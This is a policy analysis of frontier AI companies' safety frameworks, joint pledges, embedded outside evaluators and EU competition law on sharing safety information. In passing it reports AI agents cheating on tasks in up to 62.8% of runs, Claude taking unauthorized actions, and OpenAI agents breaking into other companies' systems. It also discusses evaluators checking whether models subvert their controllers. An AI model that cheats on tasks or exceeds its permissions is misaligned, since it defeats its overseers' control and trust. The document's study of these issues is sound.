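Anthropic's case concerns its research threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration of AI research at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Most of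 the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. After reading METR's public report, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded the opposite about the company's position in November.

On November 10 Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Under the 2024 policy, a model past such a threshold would have needed adequate safeguards before Anthropic could train or deploy it further. Under the current policy, Anthropic does not have to stop training or deployment, but it plans to log and analyze all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings.

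The wording leaves a further gap, because the promises to delay and the duty to obtain a full outside review apply only to a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own uncertain assessment is that its latest model has not. The company can therefore announce that it has met the threshold as an organization while no existing model triggers the strictest duties.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security could catch up. Its policy lets it pause and resume releases whenever it sees fit. The pause weakens the claim that no company can realistically act alone, but it is weak evidence for the framework, which did not require it.

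### Independent ratings and tests

Outside graders have given the frameworks low marks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores companies' risk management from their published documents, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20% in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. In December 2025 its overall grades were C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, and D or D− for the other five companies.

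Both ratings predate Anthropic's version 3 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, so they cannot show whether those revisions helped. They also depend on what a company publishes, so a company that takes precautions in secret will score badly, and one that writes well about precautions it neglects may score better than it should.

Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how AI models behave. In results it published in December 2026, AI agents cheated on their tasks in 0.8% of runs with the best model and 62.8% with the worst.

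These rates do not measure compliance, because a tendency to cheat is not one of the capabilities that trigger the frameworks' main safeguards. A company could follow its framework and still sell a model that cheats in most runs. But the variation between models does matter for minimum safeguards. If companies left to themselves produce models that behave this differently, an assessor should not assume that the most careful company's practice is typical.

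### The case for frameworks, and the five benefits

The strongest argument for the frameworks is that a company can revise its own quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and reworked the definition of its research threshold twice, admitting that the definition had "proven difficult to operationalize". If several companies had put the February definition into a contract, they would have been bound by wording that Anthropic itself found unclear within six weeks, and they would all have had to agree to any change.

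Frameworks also let companies compete on safety and learn from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Neither required a contract. Amodei argues that such influence is strongest when the most responsible company is also in the lead, though he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Companies can also follow one another in weakening their commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company will not keep, but raises the concern that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

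Frameworks come closest on disclosure, one of the five benefits that an alternative must match. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and publicly grades its progress on a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals, building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. The remaining weakness is that disclosures are hard to compare, because each company picks its own thresholds and measures. An agreed reporting format could fix that without delaying any product.

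Companies' safety frameworks do little to help them warn each other of dangers. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model, which is far too slow to help a rival whose own agents might escape within days. Frameworks also cannot guarantee minimum safeguards across the industry, because a company may set high thresholds for applying safeguards or publish no framework. A binding agreement would improve on this only if companies with poor safeguards joined it.

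Verification is improving but still depends on the company under review. Even after METR's review, informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, so a rival deciding whether to keep waiting would have had no clear answer. Companies could remedy much of this, without promising one another anything, by giving evaluators a standing right to publish a simple verdict on compliance.

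Safety frameworks are least able to match binding agreements in getting a company to hold back while its rivals advance. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed releases and paused some training, but that neither is stopping. Their record supports relying on frameworks for delays of several weeks. Longer delays are harder to secure this way, because both companies state in their policies that their actions may depend on their rivals, and one company's policy cannot determine what the others will do.

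## Testing joint public pledges

A joint pledge has an advantage over a single company's own framework because several companies make the same promise on the same day, in front of a government that may ask about it later. Companies made the two main pledges at the White House in 2023 and the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, so enough time has passed to compare what they promised with what they did.

### What the companies promised

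The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies promised to have outside experts help test their models for dangerous capabilities, work toward sharing information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on each major release, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

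None of this obliges a company to withhold a model, even one that does badly in its tests. The July 2023 version also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company behind the leaders could argue that its new models fell outside the pledge. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

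The companies also promised restraint in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

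But each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by estimated risk or by the safeguards in place. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one released a model that the other would have withheld. To narrow this gap, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a later discussion linked to the Paris summit, explains that this is hard because frontier models keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents from which to estimate risk. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

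| Promise | Pledge | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Seoul | Whether the company published one, and when |
| Report on each major release | White House | Whether a report exists, though the pledge sets no deadline |
| Reward people who report flaws | White House | Whether the company has such a program |
| Protect unreleased weights | Both | Very little without access to the company |
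| Empower safety teams | White House | Almost nothing, because the pledge does not define it |
| Do not develop or deploy above the thresholds | Seoul | Whether the company obeyed a limit it chose itself, and only with inside access |

The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach, even to weaken it, if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did when it ended its unconditional commitment in February 2026. The promise not to develop or deploy makes no exception for careless rivals, so a critic could say that Anthropic's new policy contradicts it. Anthropic could answer that it sets its own thresholds and may consider its rivals' models when it estimates risk. No court or regulator is responsible for settling such a dispute.

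### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI) and two from later ones, Magic and Nvidia.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If all eight are counted as failing to publish, the publication rate was 60% well after the deadline.

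Some of the missing companies matter more than others. Inflection had largely stopped competing by the time it signed, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months earlier. Mistral, Zhipu and Minimax are serious competitors, so their silence weakens the pledge much more than IBM's half-measure does.

Some of the published frameworks also lack promises that the Seoul text requires. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This means 30% of the signatories had put both parts of the promise not to develop or deploy in writing. That share predates Anthropic's 2026 revision and may now be lower.

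It is even harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found the commitments too vague for readers to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore write much better frameworks by combining practices already in use, so the limits of the science do not fully explain the low scores.

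### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own documents published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They disagreed on 117, partly because the commitments are ambiguous, and the whole team then settled the final scores.

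The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is surprising, since companies have good reason to advertise these rewards, which attract no reports if nobody has heard of them.

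Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no such models and so could hardly fail. The companies that did make them averaged 84%. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but they would surely have done so anyway to sell the models.

Like the outside ratings of safety frameworks, the scores depend on what companies disclose, so they may understate what companies did, especially on security. The study could also overstate the pledge's effect, because there was no way to tell what the companies would have done without it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The gap could mean the Forum helps its members comply, but they are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents.

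The disagreement between the two scorers may matter more than the average when comparing the pledges with a binding agreement. If companies put the White House commitments into a contract word for word and attached a penalty to each, a court would still have to decide what "empowering trust and safety teams" means. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify a goal and the evidence that would satisfy it, match each promise to the companies it suits, and allow the public to verify compliance. A contract would also need the first and third, but companies can adopt all three without a contract. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already follow some of this advice.

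### Disputes over compliance

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Critics pointed out that Google had promised the White House a report on each significant public release. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card on April 16, about three weeks after the public started using the model, and critics complained that the card contained little about safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

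Both sides had reasonable arguments, because neither pledge sets a publication date or specifies whether an experimental release counts. The Seoul text also exempts companies from disclosures that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A sentence in the pledge requiring a report on the day anyone outside the company can first use a model would have settled most of the dispute.

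xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since been absorbed into SpaceXAI, published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The draft covered only future models not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project noticed that the deadline had passed with no word on xAI's official channels. xAI published the finished framework in August, more than three months late. A count of published frameworks taken that spring would have included xAI, although it had no policy that applied to the models it was selling.

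Another dispute concerned an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet provided this access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A government that wants a summit to look successful is poorly placed to enforce the promises made there.

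In all three disputes the companies were late or vague, but none openly refused to comply. Delay can still defeat a pledge's purpose, because a pre-release test is useless after the release. Companies have also often published something by the time a critic establishes that they are late.

### Later pledges

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance, with promises about adversarial testing, safety organization and transparency. This counts against the assumption that Chinese developers will never join such pledges. But three Chinese developers, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's list of safety frameworks included none from them.

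At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns catastrophic risk, so the New Delhi pledge adds almost nothing to the Seoul one as an alternative to a safety contract.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump posted on September 29, 2026, is more relevant. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four practices that the accord recommends: internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team. According to Deutscher,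 the companies that signed already had several of these in place. Representatives are to meet regularly to work out standards, which calls for care under competition law.

Unlike the Seoul text, the accord contains no promise to hold back a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary slightly understates the provisions on auditors, which are more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) observed that the first of those commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing. The accord does assign that job, although each company picks its own auditor.

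### Employee-like access for outside evaluators

According to Constantin, Altman responded within a day to Amodei's September promise on outside evaluators, calling evaluators with employee-like access a great idea, writing that OpenAI would do the same and saying he would have more to share soon. The two companies never wrote a common text, but both promises were public, and Altman's referred to Amodei's.

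Anthropic began after 33 days, and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, that a team from METR had started work. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture were also acting as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

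METR's first assessment under this arrangement appeared on November 5. Anthropic redacted it heavily, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic therefore delivered the access quickly but the freedom to publish only in part.

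OpenAI took 65 days and delivered something narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced pilots with METR and three other organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them. Transluce, which investigates how AI models behave, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

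This differs from Altman's promise because OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow a suspicion from one project to the next. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

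Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of employee-level access but is still good news, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. He also notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. The pilot may well satisfy the accord, which only calls for an external auditor, and a company that has made two overlapping promises can choose to be judged by the weaker one.

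NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. By December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps so much that Apollo could not tell whether the models can act against users. OpenAI can fairly answer that it calls the pilot a first phase and may widen access later.

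Apollo Research had warned of this outcome in September, writing in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the evaluators' findings when making decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results.

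This episode complicates the argument for both sides. Supporters of voluntary measures can point out that one company's promise brought outside evaluators into two rival companies within about two months, with no contract. But OpenAI diluted a promise that was easy to keep, as supporters of a binding agreement can point out, so first-mover disadvantage cannot explain much of the shortfall. OpenAI may have been worried about leaks, and a contract would not remove that worry. A contract would have defined "employee-like", but a joint pledge could also do so with a one-page annex listing the systems that evaluators may see.

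### Joint pledges and the five benefits

Joint pledges have had their greatest effect on disclosure. The leading developers now normally publish frameworks and release reports, and outsiders can easily see who has not. Developers can still publish late, as Google did.

The pledges have brought companies into organizations that could pass on warnings, but there is much less evidence that they do so. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies had joined some forum for sharing information. Only seven could show that their forum shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the US government. Some sharing is bound to be confidential, so the true figures may be higher.

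The pledges are weak on minimum safeguards because they set no common minimum. An average score of 53% is little reassurance when protection depends on the least careful company. More worryingly, eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them, such as Salesforce and Adobe, are not frontier developers, which makes the zeros less serious than they look, but Meta is a frontier developer and also scored zero.

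Neither pledge explains much of the restraint companies have shown. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 under its own framework, and Anthropic decided on its own to delay its next model. Both companies had published frameworks before they went to Seoul. The Seoul pledge is the only joint pledge in which companies promise to hold back a model, and no company's compliance with that promise has been tested in public.

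The pledges of 2023 and 2024 lacked verification. The evaluators who arrived in autumn 2026 have started to provide it, which is the most promising development so far. But they still answer only questions that the companies have agreed to, and none yet has an ongoing duty to tell a company's rivals whether it is keeping its promises.

### Whether partial compliance is better than no pledge

Defenders of pledges can reply that partly kept pledges are still worthwhile, and the timing of the frameworks supports this view. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. An entry on METR's website dated February 8, 2025, two days before the Paris summit, lists eight publishers, including Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The EU's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so legal duties were not yet the main reason. Companies that had no framework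 published one around the date they had promised, which is about the strongest evidence in the record that the pledges had an effect.

Wang and colleagues also mention a drawback of public commitments, which can give the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators may then wait, and customers may trust a model more than they should. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promises but told the press that they would have to be accompanied by regulatory measures, which is a sensible way to keep the promises from delaying legislation.

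The value of partial compliance depends on what benefit the pledge is meant to produce. If twelve of twenty companies disclose their safety policies, the public learns roughly what those twelve plan to do, and each further company adds something. If twelve of twenty keep a dangerous capability behind safeguards, anyone who wants it can go to one of the other eight that can supply it. Partial compliance with a pledge of restraint also weakens the confidence that the pledge depends on. In the two-company game with a pledge that lapses when a rival releases, A should hold only if it believes B will hold with a probability above 1/c. If A took the 60% publication rate as its estimate of that probability, it would hold only if c, the cost of breaking the pledge, were above about 1.67. The 60% estimate is probably too low for the handful of companies at the frontier, since Anthropic, Google, Meta,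 OpenAI and xAI all published something, but it may also be too high because publishing a document costs far less than withholding a product.

The legal test compares a binding contract with a realistic pledge, which may be better drafted than those of 2023 and 2024. Frameworks that companies already publish do not count as benefits of the contract.

A contract also cannot be credited with restraining companies that would never sign it. Mistral, for example, had not published even the voluntary framework it promised in Seoul, and it seems unlikely to accept penalties for releasing a model too early. The most likely signatories are the large American developers, which already have the best record of compliance. The case for a contract therefore has to rest on evidence that the leading developers would break or rewrite promises under pressure from one another, and that a better-drafted pledge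 would not stop them, rather than on the record of companies that ignored the pledges.

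## Testing shared information and technical standards

A careful company can still release a dangerous model if it does not know about an attack that defeats its safeguards, or if its tests miss part of what the model can do. Shared information and technical standards can close these gaps in knowledge. Because neither requires a company to promise restraint, both are easier to defend under competition law than a release ban, but they are also doubtful substitutes for one.

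### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. Settling the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers took about a year, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

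Members can share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) or ways of corrupting training data.
- Threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

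Members of the Frontier Model Forum share the information confidentially through legal and technical channels that the Forum built. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including better safeguards, safety tests and plans for responding to incidents.

The Forum's descriptions do not list excluded subjects, but prices, customers, release dates and research budgets fit none of the three categories, and winning business from a rival is not a permitted use. The boundary is least clear for capabilities of concern, because a company that tells its rivals that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also reveals something about its next product.

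There is some evidence that members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements across member companies.

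None of these accounts contains figures, and the public does not know how many warnings members have sent, how quickly others acted on them, which safeguards changed or whether some members receive information without sharing any. The May account is the latest listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, and it predates OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. That incident would have been a good test of the arrangement, but there is no public record of what the other members learned through the Forum, or when.

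Members have a commercial reason to share some of this information. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanging ways to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on a stronger model's answers, violating the owner's terms. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that such copying transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is a real safety concern, but preventing the copying also protects the companies' revenue.

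The closest example in the European Commission's 2023 guidelines concerns social media platforms that exchange details of people selling counterfeit goods. The Commission does not treat this as a restriction by object, because the exchange aims to stop the counterfeits. AI companies that exchange signs of distillation could rely on the same reasoning. That reasoning would help them much less if they agreed on which customers to refuse, a decision each company should make alone.

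### What EU law lets rivals tell one another

The rules focus on commercially sensitive information, which a company in a competitive market would keep to itself to protect its position. Typical examples are costs, production capacity and plans to enter a market. Non-confidential technical matters that concern a whole industry, such as standards or health and safety, are generally not sensitive.

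An information exchange restricts competition by object if the information is sensitive and can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of what the companies will do on the market. Past cases include exchanges about future product characteristics that matter to consumers, and the European Commission cites its diesel decision against the carmakers as an example. An exchange can restrict competition by object even if its purpose is good. Companies that claim their exchange helps competition must show benefits that are specific to it and large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about the harm. If they succeed, an authority has to examine the exchange's actual effects before it can find a restriction.

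| Information | Risk | Reason | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak pattern | Low | It helps rivals repair their safeguards and reveals little about the sender's plans | Send it to security staff, without naming customers or unreleased models |
| An evaluation method | Low | It is a technical matter for the whole industry | Publish it, or offer it to every developer |
| A model's test results before launch | Medium to high | They describe a future product and may show how near it is | Give them to an evaluator, and publish them at launch |
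| A release date | High | It tells rivals when they will face a new product | Do not share it |

Pre-launch test results are the hardest case because they are useful for both safety and business. Suppose company A tells company B in May that the model it plans to launch in June has failed a test of its biological safeguards. B may check its own model for the same flaw, which is good for the public. B also learns that A will probably miss its June launch, so B can delay its own price cut or launch. A could provide most of the safety benefit by describing the flaw without mentioning the model or the test date.

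Safety rarely depends on releasing a model on a particular date. If a flaw affects every company's models, the companies may need to agree on when to disclose it so that all of them can fix it first, but they can do this without discussing release dates.

### Aggregation, delay and intermediaries

Companies can make sensitive information safer to share by aggregating it, waiting until it is older, or passing it through an independent third party. Each method works less well in frontier AI than in most industries.

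Combining companies' figures does little to hide each one when few companies take part. Suppose five companies tell an intermediary how many days safety work added to their last release, and the intermediary reports an average of 45. If Company A's figure was 60, it can work out that the other four averaged (5 × 45 − 60) ÷ 4, or about 41 days, which reveals little about any one of them. If only two companies take part, the same calculation gives A its rival's exact figure, 30 days. The European Commission warns that even aggregated data can help companies collude in a very tight and stable oligopoly. The frontier AI market is tight but hardly stable, because it changes so quickly, and this somewhat lowers the risk.

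In past cases the Commission has treated company data more than a year old as historical and harmless, though there is no fixed rule. AI companies whose development is a few months apart could learn little about one another's plans from test results that old. Delayed sharing therefore suits statistics about research or safety spending, but it would defeat the purpose of an urgent warning about escaping agents.

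For urgent warnings, limiting who receives them makes more sense. The Commission recommends "clean teams", small groups of employees who take no part in commercial operations and are bound by strict confidentiality rules. An AI company could let its security engineers read a rival's warning and keep it from the people who plan releases. This can be hard because the specialists who understand a dangerous capability may also advise on whether a model is ready.

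An independent intermediary, which the Commission calls a trustee, can collect each company's information and pass on only what the others need. In one of the Commission's examples, the makers of essential medicines face repeated shortages and want to pool data on demand and capacity. Only a consultant receives the sensitive figures, every manufacturer can join whether or not it belongs to the industry association, and the exchange stops when the shortage is no longer urgent. An AI evaluator could likewise read every company's results and tell all of them that a certain type of safeguard fails, without identifying the model.

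But a prohibited exchange is still unlawful when it goes through an intermediary. If A gives the evaluator a release date and expects it to reach B, the law treats this much as if A had told B directly. The evaluator could be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition can apply to a consultancy that helped run a cartel, even though it did not compete in the cartel's market.

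This affects one of the more promising substitutes for a binding agreement, in which every company appoints the same evaluator and the evaluator tells each of them how the others are doing. If the evaluator privately tells competitors that company A has passed its final safety test, they can infer that A is probably about to launch. It would be safer for the evaluator to publish regular verdicts on whether each company is following its own policy, which customers could also use.

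Leaving rivals out of an exchange can also restrict competition. If the information is important for competing and the members hold much of the market, outsiders are at a disadvantage. In *Insurance Ireland* (2022), the participants in a shared database accounted for 98% of the market. The Forum's agreement still covers only its own members, although the Forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier companies. Safety is also a reason to include outsiders, because a developer that never hears about a jailbreak cannot defend against it. The Forum could charge newcomers a fair fee and require them to contribute information.

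### The three-company collaboration

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the joint safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. Spokespeople for the other two companies did not immediately comment.

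The comparison with airlines works for some kinds of cooperation, since airlines that share near-miss reports still choose their own routes and fares. But the story does not cover what the three companies exchanged, who took part or whether the work went through the Forum. They may have been swapping jailbreak patterns, which would be low-risk, or discussing how fast to develop their next models, which would be riskier.

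In one of the European Commission's examples, competitors who expect stricter environmental rules meet regularly to prepare a joint position for lawmakers. They may exchange historical information about their existing products. If they start to discuss products in development, or how each would react to the others, they risk reaching a common understanding that restricts competition by object. AI companies that jointly prepare proposals for a law on pacing would be in much the same position. They could easily make the same mistake, because it is hard to discuss how long a legal waiting period should be without mentioning one's own plans.

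American companies may get clearer rules at home. A bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. According to Claims Journal, lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill by mid-September, though any AI proposal looked unlikely to pass in 2026. The bill largely covers information that Forum members already share, so it would mainly remove legal doubt. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that US law already gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. None of this would protect companies in Europe, but it weakens the claim that they need special permission to warn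 one another.

### A standard and an agreement to comply with it

A technical standard for testing cyber capabilities might specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. Companies can write such a standard together without agreeing to follow it, or they can also promise one another not to sell any model that fails it.

EU law treats these very differently. Under paragraphs 451 to 457 of the 2023 guidelines, a standard-setting agreement generally falls outside Article 101(1) if it meets four conditions:

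1. All competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard.
2. The procedure is transparent, so that interested parties can follow the work at each stage.
3. Nobody has an obligation to comply.
4. Anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which includes licenses for any patents it depends on.

An agreement that fails to meet one of these conditions is not automatically unlawful, but the companies must then assess its effects themselves. The risk of infringement rises sharply if members bind themselves to make only products that comply with the standard. The European Commission also states that making a standard obligatory for an industry is "in principle not indispensable". This is the most direct official statement comparing voluntary and binding measures, and it means that companies that want a compulsory AI safety standard must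 justify it.

The Commission bases this view on *Philips/VCR*, a 1970s case in which makers of video recorders could make only equipment that followed Philips's system. The Commission accepted that compatible cassettes were useful, but found that the makers could have achieved compatibility by following the standard whenever they built that type of recorder, while remaining free to build other types. The AI equivalent would be a rule that any company claiming to have run a standard test must have run it properly.

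This reasoning suits compatibility standards better than safety standards. A buyer who chose a different video system harmed nobody else, and the standard still worked for everyone who used it, whereas a company that ignores a standard for biological safeguards endangers people who never chose its model. The words "in principle" allow for that argument, but the companies would have to show that a voluntary standard had failed or was very likely to fail.

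A standard can also harm competition without being compulsory. The Commission describes a safety standard whose technical details exclude a newcomer's equally good product for no objective reason. An AI standard could do this by requiring one kind of monitoring that only the largest developers can afford, even though another method catches as many attacks. Requiring a result instead, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, would avoid the problem. Giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance also needs a justification, so companies should hesitate before appointing a single evaluator for the whole industry.

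### The safe harbor for sustainability standards

The guidelines contain a separate safe harbor for sustainability standards, which is more generous on the most important point here because it lets members bind themselves to comply.

| | General standards | Sustainability standards |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Open to all competitors, with a transparent procedure | The same |
| Members' duty to comply | None | Permissible, if members remain free to do more |
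| Outsiders' duty to comply | None | None |
| Access to the standard | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory | Effective and non-discriminatory, including for latecomers |
| Sensitive information | Under the ordinary rules on exchange | Only what the standard needs |
| Effect on the market | No fixed limit | Either no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or a combined market share of at most 20% |

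Even if an authority accepted AI safety as a sustainability goal, the companies would almost certainly exceed the 20% market-share limit, since a standard without the market leaders would be pointless. They would then have to show that the standard does not significantly raise prices or lower quality. Some safeguards would pass easily, but others are expensive, such as the monitoring that added about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needed. Filters that refuse a biologist's legitimate questions also lower the model's quality for that biologist.

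The companies can still cite the safe harbor in their favor. It shows that the Commission does not regard every binding standard among competitors as suspect, and that the freedom to exceed the standard is an important safeguard. A binding minimum for AI safeguards that met the other conditions would be much easier to defend than a common release date.

### Frontier AI standards in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is the most active source of common practices. Its *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of AI agents. These are guidance, so members can follow, adapt or ignore them.

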